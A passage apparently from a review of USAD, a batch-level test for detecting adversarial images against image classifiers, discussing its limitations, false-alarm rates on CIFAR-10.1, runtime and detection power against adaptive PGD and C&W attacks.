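An alarm applies to the whole batch and does not identify the attacked images. VD and PCD can each be written as a sum with one term per image, and Zhou and colleagues suggest checking the images with the largest terms first. The 5% guarantee does not cover this ranking. Discarding the whole batch would remove the need to identify the attacked images, but it would also throw away any clean ones. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) also point out this drawback of batch methods in *One Stone, Two Birds*.

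The method cannot be applied to a single image because both statistics average over pairs within the batch. The smallest batch in the experiments had 10 images. With that batch size, the method had a power of 1.000 against PGD at 4/255 on the ResNet-18, compared with 0.292 for SAMMD.

An alarm does not prove an attack, because the test responds to any difference that changes VD or PCD. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of unaltered photographs in the same ten classes, the test raised an alarm on 7.8% of batches with PCD and 9.8% with VD, compared with the intended 5%. A higher threshold reduced alarms to 1% of these batches and still caught over 99% of PGD batches at 4/255. But choosing such a threshold requires a sample of the harmless change one wants to tolerate, and CIFAR-10.1 is much more similar to the original data than, for example, photographs from a faulty camera would be.

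USAD also needs access to the classifier's hidden layer, and PCD makes it slow. A test of 50 ImageNet photographs against 50 reference images took 0.77 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds for VD alone.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method against attackers who know how it works. Against an adapted version of PGD at 4/255, USAD's power fell from 1.000 to 0.818 on batches of 10 but was still 0.998 on batches of 20. The power of VD alone fell from 1.000 to 0.186 on batches of 10 and reached only 0.614 on batches of 50. An adapted C&W attack was harder to detect. USAD raised an alarm on 44.8% of batches of 50, while a recent detector that tests images one at a time detected none of the attacked images.
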